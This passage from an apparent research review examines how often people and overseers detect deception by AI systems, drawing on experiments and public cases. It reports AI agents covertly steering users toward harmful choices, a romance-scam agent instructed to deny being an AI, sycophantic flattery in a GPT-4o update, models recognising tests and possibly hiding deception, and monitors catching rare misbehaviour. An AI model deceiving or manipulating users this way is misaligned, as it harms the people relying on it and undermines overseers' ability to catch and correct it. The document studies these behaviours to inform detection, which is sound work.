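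Two further details weaken the comparison between shoppers with and without a warning. The groups took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. Everyone had also told the recruitment platform that they were willing to join studies involving deception, so even people without a specific warning had a reason to suspect deception that users of an ordinary shop don't have.

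### What people raise without being asked

Both experiments that varied the warning measured detection with a question that could itself make people suspicious. Someone who reads "Did you notice any bias?" may think back over the conversation and doubt the agent for the first time. The rates of 8.6% and 22.3% are therefore probably higher than the share of people who had doubts while using the agent.

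The questionnaire in the first of these experiments may have prompted people even more strongly. In the sample questionnaire that Li and colleagues published, a later question reveals that the output contained manipulated content and asks how serious that is. Li and colleagues write that they asked participants about anomalies after they had finished all three tasks. If participants instead filled in a questionnaire after each task, they would have started the second and third knowing that the agent could be compromised.

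In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring unprompted detection. They told 233 participants that the study was about personalised help with decisions. Each participant read about a hypothetical person's problem, rated four ways of dealing with it, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The problems were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend.

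All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to serve the user's interests. A manipulative agent had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt.

At the end, participants described their impressions in their own words. Some mentioned hidden motives, though the researchers had not asked about them.

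| Agent | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Manipulative | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of 37 to 41 people, so even the highest, 28.9%, represents only 11 people. Across both kinds of problem, about 15% of those who talked to a manipulative agent mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with about 1% of those who talked to the neutral one.

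The low rate for the neutral agent suggests that people seldom write about hidden motives unless something in the conversation gives them a reason to. This makes a higher rate for the manipulative agents hard to explain as general cynicism about AI. The difference between the three agents was statistically significant among people with financial problems but not among those with emotional problems.

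The agent with a list of tactics seemed easier to spot in financial conversations, but about 60% of financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative agent. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the version published in the journal PNAS in September 2026, adding explicit tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Most users of each manipulative agent called it helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed financial problems with the agent that had only a hidden aim.

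The 15% is best treated as a minimum. As with the thought-listing experiments on human lies, people can have doubts and not report them, especially when the researcher asks only for general impressions. Participants may also be less suspicious when the problem is someone else's, because they have nothing to lose.

Researchers could instead record participants' doubts during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could click to flag any message that seemed manipulative. Each person saw 28 messages from the assistant, 10 of which followed a manipulative script. The flags show which messages aroused suspicion, and flags on the other 18 can be counted as false alarms. But participants who see a button for reporting manipulation also learn that manipulation is possible.

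### Models that researchers told to deceive

In all four experiments, the researchers arranged for the AI system to mislead people. Deception that a model starts on its own may be easier or harder to notice, and these experiments cannot show which.

Detection rates in these studies partly reflect how subtle the researchers make the deception. In the bookshop, the persuasive agent wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. When Salvi and colleagues told it to be subtle and to keep its descriptions similar in length, the difference fell to 29 words, and the detection score fell by almost half. Both groups had the same kinds of models, books and customers. In a pilot study with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that their agent was so obvious that participants often recognised its manipulative intent without help, so they made it subtler for the main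 experiment.

In the festival game, the instructions allowed the deceptive chatbot to lie but didn't require it to, and told both chatbots that the player would permanently shut off the one judged guilty. A chatbot with a cover story to maintain has reason to deflect questions, which may explain the hedging and the questions back to the player. The tampered agents that Li and colleagues used carried out their tasks with corrupted material or tools, so they had no cover story to maintain and perhaps no reason to sound evasive. Someone who had learned to spot deflection in the game might find nothing suspicious in their output.

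Models also mislead people without being told to, as with the false claims about tools that OpenAI found in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Another possible source of such deception is training a model on wrong answers in a narrow field, such as medical advice. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether this makes the model dishonest more generally.

Unprompted deception could be harder to notice, because a model that routinely says it has run a test may use the same words when it hasn't. It could also be easier to notice, because nobody has told the model to be subtle.

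Models may also behave differently in an experiment than in real use. The bookshop agents were told in their instructions that they were in an experiment, and the two covert agents were also told that users had consented to being deceived. A model may be more likely to mislead people under those conditions than in a real shop. Some newer models also recognise tests without being told, as Apollo Research found with GPT-6 Astra. If such a model behaves more honestly when it recognises a test, or hides its deception better, participants in experiments will see different deception from what users encounter.

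The models in these four experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may write more convincing deceptions, so the detection rates could already be out of date, even for the same tasks and warnings.

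## Do people believe AI systems by default?

Levine expects people to believe AI by default, as truth-default theory says they believe other people, although chatbot users know they are dealing with a machine and most have seen one get something wrong. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* tested the theory with AI models judging statements rather than making them. Most of the evidence on whether people believe what AI tells them comes from studies of trust and fact-checking.

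Believing a chatbot can mean assuming that its answers are accurate or assuming that it isn't trying to mislead. Truth-default theory is about the second assumption, which users can hold even when they doubt an answer's accuracy.

### Why people might believe a machine

Many people assume that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person. Communication researchers call this mental shortcut the positive machine heuristic. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 291 American adults responded to fact-checking systems. The more strongly a system's interface triggered this assumption, the more participants trusted the system.

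People also respond socially to systems that converse. The ELIZA effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding because its replies sounded human. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) cite later research that found human-like voices, first-person phrasing and empathic wording made information seem more accurate and less risky, even though its quality had not changed.

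People who ask an AI system a question can wonder whether the answer is true, but delegating a task changes what they judge. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet is more likely to check whether it works, and may never think about the system's claim that the figures came from the latest accounts.

Usage data in *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fit the idea that people believe AI systems by default. The data cover 9,830 conversations from one week, each with several exchanges. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced something such as code or a document. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in the other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

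Few users question Claude's reasoning, so a drop of 3.1 points in that rate is a fall of roughly a fifth. Users who kept refining the work were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as those who didn't, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports a difference of 14.7 points. Together, these figures imply rates of about 18% and 3%, or 16% across all conversations. Some users probably ran the code or showed the draft to a colleague instead, which the logs would not record.

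### False health advice from a conversational chatbot

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

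The researchers also varied the help participants had with checking. Some had none, while others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the answer, which one group could choose to use and another had to use.

People found the conversational chatbot more credible, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people trusted a system partly because it seemed objective and precise, as they expect machines to be. A chatbot that sounds personal and seems to have a computer's command of facts could gain trust in both ways.

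The warning icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of those who had that choice clicked, and the rest left a false health claim unchecked, although checking took only one click. People who clicked may already have had doubts, so the check may not fully explain their lower trust.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether a conversational style makes people believe falsehoods in particular or everything the chatbot tells them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) provides some evidence on this point, since its participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong.

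### Why people might doubt it

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. About 81% reported receiving an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. On average, respondents were close to neutral (3.10 on a five-point scale) on whether they assumed AI answers were accurate "unless proven otherwise". This gives little support to the idea that people believe AI by default, although people may not notice a habit that keeps them from asking whether an answer is true.

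Much of the wider public openly distrusts AI companies. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Four in ten expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% said they trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.

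Awareness of AI might also make people doubt what they read. *Generative AI Decreases Believability* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that participants leaned slightly towards judging online news false, the reverse of the usual truth bias. This finding may not apply to people who ask a chatbot for help, because they have already decided that its answer might be useful.

Labelling a source as AI does not always make people doubt it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or held another belief that most experts would reject. Counterarguments persuaded them equally whether the source was described as an AI or a human expert. The subject may matter more than the label. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that participants were sceptical of medical answers whether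 or not the chatbot displayed its confidence or sources.

### Stated distrust and actual checking

Many people who distrust AI use it anyway. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but they are also more likely to expect it to harm them and society. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a June survey that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Nearly everyone who gets health information from chatbots finds it at least somewhat helpful.

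Users may still distrust AI less than the general public does, because some of the most distrustful people don't use it. Most non-users in the February survey gave possible inaccuracies as a reason for not using it.

Surveys of how often people check AI answers seem to contradict each other. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 people, 94.7% checked some answers but not all, 3.9% never checked, and only 1.4% always did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two surveys that found much less checking. In EY's survey, fewer than one in three users verified AI content. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it.

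Differences in wording could explain much of the gap. Someone who checks one AI answer in fifty can truthfully say both that they sometimes verify answers and that they rely on them without checking. Detection depends on the share of answers that people check, which these surveys did not measure.

Conversation logs provide evidence closer to everyday use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two public collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. They found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to an answer containing something checkable, and had an AI model classify the replies. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, for example by asking for a source or offering a correction.

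This figure excludes people who checked elsewhere, and looking things up online was among the most common methods in the survey by Warren and colleagues. But it also excludes answers that got no reply, including those that users went on to use. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one such answer, and three-quarters of those answers contained something checkable, the rate would fall to about 24%. Conversations with only one answer would lower it further.

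A minority of conversations contained much of the questioning. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed at least about 71% of answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because people can find faults in code by running it. Users also often had little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

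People seem to check AI answers mainly when they already doubt them. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, asked 1,417 Germans which AI-generated answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither a disclaimer nor cited sources significantly increased people's intention to verify, and highly credible sources reduced it. People were more likely to want to verify an answer if they were already sceptical of it. Truth-default theory would predict this, but the experiment measured intentions rather than actual checking, and people's doubts were about accuracy rather than deception.

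### Expecting mistakes without suspecting an aim

People can ask a chatbot for a source without wondering whether it is trying to mislead them. The 28.7% rate therefore doesn't necessarily show more suspicion than Clare's thought-listing experiment, in which people who had not been asked about honesty mentioned it for only 4% of messages.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied how ChatGPT users understand misleading output. They use the term "banal deception" for output that misleads people without the system aiming to, so most of what they studied was error. They surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States, all of whom had received answers they considered deceptive. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (53.6%) and outdated information (47.3%). Only 16.4% reported fabricated stories.

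Even in this group, only 8.6% always checked ChatGPT's answers. After receiving misleading output, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

The researchers interviewed 12 of these people in early 2024. Nine said ChatGPT did not deceive intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. One, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." A solicitor who checked almost every answer in detail admitted that he would accept an answer on an unfamiliar subject as true.

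Incompetence was a sensible explanation for most of what the interviewees described, but users may explain a real deception in the same way. The survey by Warren and colleagues shows that people naturally think of checking as a search for mistakes. They most often checked to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to be sure before sharing them (52.2%). Of the reasons the survey offered, concern about bias came closest to suspicion of a hidden aim.

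Someone who expects mistakes may choose a check that is useless against deception. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some just asked the same chatbot again. Asking again might correct a slip, but it offers little protection if the chatbot gave its first answer to further some aim. Biswas and Lin would still count the question "Are you sure?" as checking.

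Fact-checking also misses deception by omission. A travel assistant that secretly favours one hotel chain can give the correct price and quote genuine reviews while leaving out a better hotel next door. To catch it, a user would have to ask why the assistant recommended that hotel.

Even when a check exposes a false statement, a user who thinks it was a mistake will probably correct it and carry on, whereas one who suspects it was deliberate has reason to re-examine earlier answers and report the system.

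People don't seem to readily apply their distrust of AI companies to a particular conversation, though it could make them more alert to hidden aims. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues described in the previous section, only about 15% of those who talked to a manipulative agent mentioned an ulterior motive. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily objected to obvious commercial agendas and false claims of authority, but they often missed flattery and excessive politeness or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, even with a neutral reply alongside.

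People's beliefs about what chatbots are may affect whether they believe them by default. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people who watched videos presenting chatbots as companions believed more strongly that chatbots can have mental capacities such as intentions. A follow-up with 604 people had the same result. Those viewers might find it easier to imagine a chatbot with a hidden aim, but they might also expect a companion to mean well.

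Users may also check answers less often as models improve. One of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed began to verify ChatGPT's answers only after noticing a mistake. Users of more accurate models will see fewer mistakes that prompt them to check, but those models won't necessarily be less likely to deceive them.

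## Is AI deception found out later?

When people discover that another person has lied to them, they usually do so after the event. If AI deception is also discovered later, it matters less that few people notice it during a conversation. By the rough estimate given earlier, later evidence would have to expose about 43% of the lies people miss at first for the total to match the laboratory hit rate. Researchers have not measured that percentage for AI, but a few experiments and two public cases show how people find out and how much finding out helps them.

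### Spotting the AI after learning there was one

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds trust by text message over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. The researchers told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was an AI agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent added typos and delays to its messages, and the researchers had told it to deny being an AI.

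Some participants briefly doubted that the agent was human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. One participant asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. On the last day, both the AI and the human partner asked participants to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%.

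The researchers then revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. If each participant either knew the answer or guessed at random, about 82% knew it, compared with about 13% of the players in the Italian festival game. The sample was small, but even the low end of the plausible range (71% correct) is well above chance.

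Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as more obvious after learning the answer. They think participants overlooked or explained away odd moments during the week, then reinterpreted them as signs of a machine once they knew there was one. Victims of human scams often recognise the warning signs in hindsight too.

Hindsight bias could have made the answer seem obvious, but it doesn't explain why participants got it right. If they had only been reinterpreting innocent quirks as suspicious, they would have picked the human about as often as the AI. The chats must have contained real clues, which participants remembered and could use once they had a reason to. This fits truth-default theory, with the researchers' announcement triggering the suspicion.

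The researchers told participants that exactly one of their two partners was an AI. This gave participants a reason for suspicion and meant they only had to compare the two. A scam victim usually has no such comparison, and nobody explains the deception to them afterward.

Confessions expose some human lies, but an AI system may have instructions never to confess. Gressel and colleagues gave their agent's instructions to three commercial models and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may admit it more often.

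### Whether a correction undoes the false belief

Finding out about a deception would help little if people kept the beliefs it gave them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model, which argued for or against it. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

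The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. When the AI argued for the theory, participants' belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants rated this AI no more biased than the one that argued against the theory, and they thought its arguments were stronger.

The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information. A second AI went through the conversation with them and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction. Corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth study, which used newer models.

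The conditions favoured the correction. It came within minutes, before participants could act on the belief, and the second AI had the full transcript and the first AI's hidden instructions. Belief was last measured straight afterwards, so the drop might not have lasted. Some of the drop may also reflect new arguments against the theory, since talking to an AI that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1 points even among people no AI had misled.

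Rebutting false claims also does little against deception that uses true ones. In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue using only accurate information. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims supporting the conspiracy theories as false, yet belief rose by 4.6 points. Someone who later checked those claims one by one would find few errors.

### What people noticed over eight weeks

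Most users of a deceptive system will never receive a correction, so it matters whether they become suspicious over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing this in ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

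The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Participants seldom encountered it, since the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention.

Velez and colleagues measured indirectly whether participants noticed a chatbot's covert persuasion. At the end, participants rated statements about the chatbot on a five-point scale. Those it had covertly tried to persuade agreed slightly more that it was "trying to persuade" them (by 0.131 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.122 points).

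These averages do not show how many people noticed. If noticing raised each person's rating of the first statement by two points, about 7% of the group noticed, or 11% of those who saw at least one mention. If it raised the rating by one point, the figures would be about 13% and 22%. The ratings also can't show when people became suspicious or whether they had identified basic income as the subject. As in the experiments on forewarning, the statements may have prompted some of the suspicion, and participants knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive material.

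Participants did little about whatever they noticed. They trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the researchers were paying everyone to keep using it. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or to keep using it after the study. After eight weeks, there was some unease but no sign that most participants had worked out what was happening.

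A separate test during the first four weeks suggests that influence can outlast the conversation when nobody corrects it. Some participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. Some claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

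The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. But members may have had doubts that they kept to themselves. The forum's rules appear to restrict public accusations, since the moderators later had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts under their announcement.

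The moderators did not discover the experiment either. According to their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the researchers wrote to them about it. The message arrived on 17 March 2025, about four months after the first comments. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its response, so forum members did not learn of the experiment until 26 April, 40 days after the message.

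Reddit had already removed some of the 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service. The moderators listed 13 that were still active, which implies that about 21 were gone. Yet Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment in advance, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit apparently stopped many of the accounts without anyone recognising that they belonged to a single AI experiment.

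The deception came to light only when the researchers disclosed it, as they had planned. If they had said nothing, the accounts might have stayed undiscovered for much longer. An influence campaign or a company with a hidden commercial aim would not plan to disclose its deception.

### An update that users noticed within days

Users exposed a different kind of misleading behaviour much faster in April 2025, after OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. It praised bad ideas, reinforced doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

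This is a borderline case of deception. The company had not intended the behaviour but had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can favour agreeable answers. When a model praises a poor plan because praise earns approval, the user forms a false belief without knowing the reason for the praise.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers said before the update launched that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it could see from feedback and usage that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

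VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and concern among users, AI experts and former executives. OpenAI had not announced the update, so these users had no specific warning. The case shows that people can notice misleading AI behaviour unprompted, but it doesn't show what percentage of users did.

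The problem was also easier to notice because it was new, so regular users could compare the model's replies with those of the week before. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. A milder tendency without a sudden change might have attracted less attention.

### What helps and hinders discovery

A large number of users can expose a deception that almost none of them notice. Suppose that each person has a chance p of noticing and reporting a problem, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is:

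chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If only one user in a thousand would report the problem, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 5,000 users would report it, but on average only five would.

The calculation assumes that everyone encounters the same problem and that somebody can recognise a report when it arrives. Both assumptions held for the GPT-4o update. Velez and colleagues mention a more blatant example from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users needed no expertise to see that this was odd.

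Many people could read each comment on Reddit, but they had little to connect one comment with another. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so readers of one discussion would rarely have seen two of them together, and the accounts posed as different people. An AI agent that misleads one company about one supplier is even harder to expose by comparing cases, because there is only one case.

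Third parties expose many human lies, but they are absent from private conversations. Some people bring them in by asking strangers for advice. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit discussions in which people wondered whether someone they were talking to was an AI, including one from a dating forum that asked what to do "when you suspect AI". But people who post such questions are already suspicious, and the collection doesn't show how many others never ask.

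AI deception in writing leaves a record, which can make it easier to discover later than a spoken lie. A user can reread a chatbot's exact words, and an investigator can search thousands of conversations for a pattern. After Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, Jaidka and Ahmed analysed them and found that 43% claimed some personal or professional identity. Outsiders could not have analysed private chats this way unless users or the company had shared them.

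A transcript does not show what the system would have said without its hidden aim. A user who got enthusiastic praise for a business plan never sees the candid assessment they might have received. If the business fails, they may blame the market or themselves.

Outside researchers can recover part of the missing comparison by repeatedly asking a system the same questions and looking for changes or a consistent slant. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits, arguing that covert persuasion must appear somewhere in a chatbot's responses. Their argument is sound for a slant that reaches many users, but less convincing for deception that depends on one user's files or history, because an auditor would need to reproduce those too.

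On this evidence, people could plausibly later discover the required 43% of missed deceptions where an AI's false claims have visible consequences or reach many people in the same form. There is little reason to expect a figure that high for private advice when nobody sees the alternative.

### Discovery and protection

Discovering a deception protects the person it misled only if they hear about it in time to avoid the harm, or if they can undo the harm afterwards. The catch rate, as defined earlier, does not distinguish between a user who spots a false claim before acting on it and a researcher who finds it in an archive a year later.

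In the romance-scam study, participants learned the truth after almost half of them had installed the AI's app. In a real scam, they might have sent money by then. Costello and colleagues showed that a quick correction can reverse a belief, but a purchase or a payment may be harder to reverse. Even in the bookshop experiment, where shoppers could still change their choice, learning which books were sponsored made a difference of only about five percentage points.

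Discovery helped different people in the two public cases. OpenAI's rollback protected users who asked for advice later, but it could not withdraw the advice the model had already given. The Reddit experiment was disclosed only after it had ended, so the disclosure prevented none of its deceptions. The moderators left the remaining comments online for a time so members could see what the accounts had told them. Members who had changed their minds could then reconsider, but only if they saw the announcement and recognised the account.

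Disclosure can also make people suspicious of honest speakers. After the Reddit announcement, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, questioned whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A forum for changing people's minds depends on that trust, and the announcement gave members no way to tell whether later posters were human.

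## Do trained overseers catch more than users?

People whose job is to check an AI system's work should catch more deception than its users do. An exam marker, a code reviewer or an auditor expects to find things wrong, so they should be less inclined to believe by default. Laboratory rates come from people who know to expect deception, so they might be a fair guide to what overseers catch, even if they overstate what users catch.

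This may be roughly true of auditors who have a particular reason to suspect a system. But most oversight is routine, and the evidence on routine review is less encouraging.

### What experience and training add

Bond and DePaulo found that professionals judge lies no better than other people, and other work mostly agrees. Aamodt and Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found no significant link between accuracy and experience, education, age, gender or confidence. It appeared in the same year as Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis and probably shares many of its studies, so it is not independent confirmation. But according to Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a 2017 meta-analysis of adults judging whether children were lying also found that both professionals and laypeople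 were generally no better than chance.

Experience may make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Strong, but Wrong* asked police officers and students how well they thought they could detect deception. Officers with more years of service rated themselves slightly higher (correlation of 0.21), although none had ever been trained in lie detection.

One explanation is that lie-catchers practise without learning whether they were right. An officer who believes a liar, or a reviewer who approves a misleading report, may never find out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because giving people feedback on their judgements in experiments helps only a little.

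*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 30 studies that compared trained judges with untrained ones. Training in nonverbal signs had small effects. Training in verbal content, meaning what people say rather than how they look or sound, worked better.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations overall. In a typical test of 16 messages, chance alone would give judges' scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the gain is roughly four points, such as from 54% to 58%. In the 11 studies that scored lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths.

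Training therefore does more than a warning. Trained judges caught more lies without accusing more honest people, so they had become somewhat better at distinguishing lies from truth.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to AI. The advantage of verbal training sounds promising because most AI output is text, but the verbal signs that psychologists teach mostly concern how people describe events they have or haven't lived through, and a language model has lived through none of the events it describes. The police trainees who learned to withhold evidence improved far more, but by changing how they questioned suspects.

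Most overseers of AI systems have expertise in the subject matter, such as programming or medicine, but no training in lie detection. Knowing the subject helped people judge human speakers, though in the experiment with tampered AI agents, technical specialists noticed no more than other participants.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and it is a further problem even for a suspicious expert.

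The earlier table of base rates uses a fixed hit rate of 47%, but the prevalence effect is evidence that the hit rate falls when lies are rare.

Radiologists first raised the concern that observers miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues brought it into research on visual search in 2005, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. For example, an observer who missed one target in ten when they were common would miss four in ten when they were rare.

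The miss rate for lies can't rise fourfold, because laboratory judges already miss more than half of them. Signal detection theory offers a way to translate the effect. Going from 10% of targets missed to 40% is equivalent to raising the criterion by about one standard deviation:

z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

If Bond and DePaulo's average judges became more cautious by the same amount, their hit rate would fall from about 48% to 14%. This is only an illustration, since the 10% starting point is invented and the calculation assumes that people miss rare targets purely because they demand more evidence.

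Someone who has answered "nothing there" hundreds of times may also miss a rare target by reflexively giving that answer before finishing the search. Attention drifts too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

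The same pattern appeared with malicious email in a simulated clerical job. Each participant handled 300 email interactions, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. A filter that removes most attacks could therefore make people more likely to miss the rest, because the remaining attacks are rarer. Similarly, as AI models become more honest, reviewers would see fewer deceptions but might catch a smaller share of them.

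Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and says researchers have found it hard to eliminate. Lack of suspicion can't explain it, because baggage screeners know that someone may try to smuggle a weapon and their job is to look for one.

Results from a baggage-search game suggest that reviewers who look for common and rare problems at once tend to miss the rarest ones. Players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players seemed to adjust their search to how often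 each item appeared.

Code reviewers are in a similar position. They often find ordinary bugs, which keeps them looking for bugs, but serious deception may be rarer than anything in the game's rarest group, and a reviewer could work for months without seeing a case. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in about one GPT-6 Astra task in 1,600, and not all of that was deception.

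The comparison with visual search has limits. A knife in a suitcase is recognizable once someone notices it, but a deceptive report may look no different from an honest one. Some deceptions also cause later failures that draw attention to them. The visual-search results therefore can't provide a catch rate for deception, but they give good reason to expect a lower rate in routine work than in an experiment where half the messages are lies.

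### AI-written exam scripts

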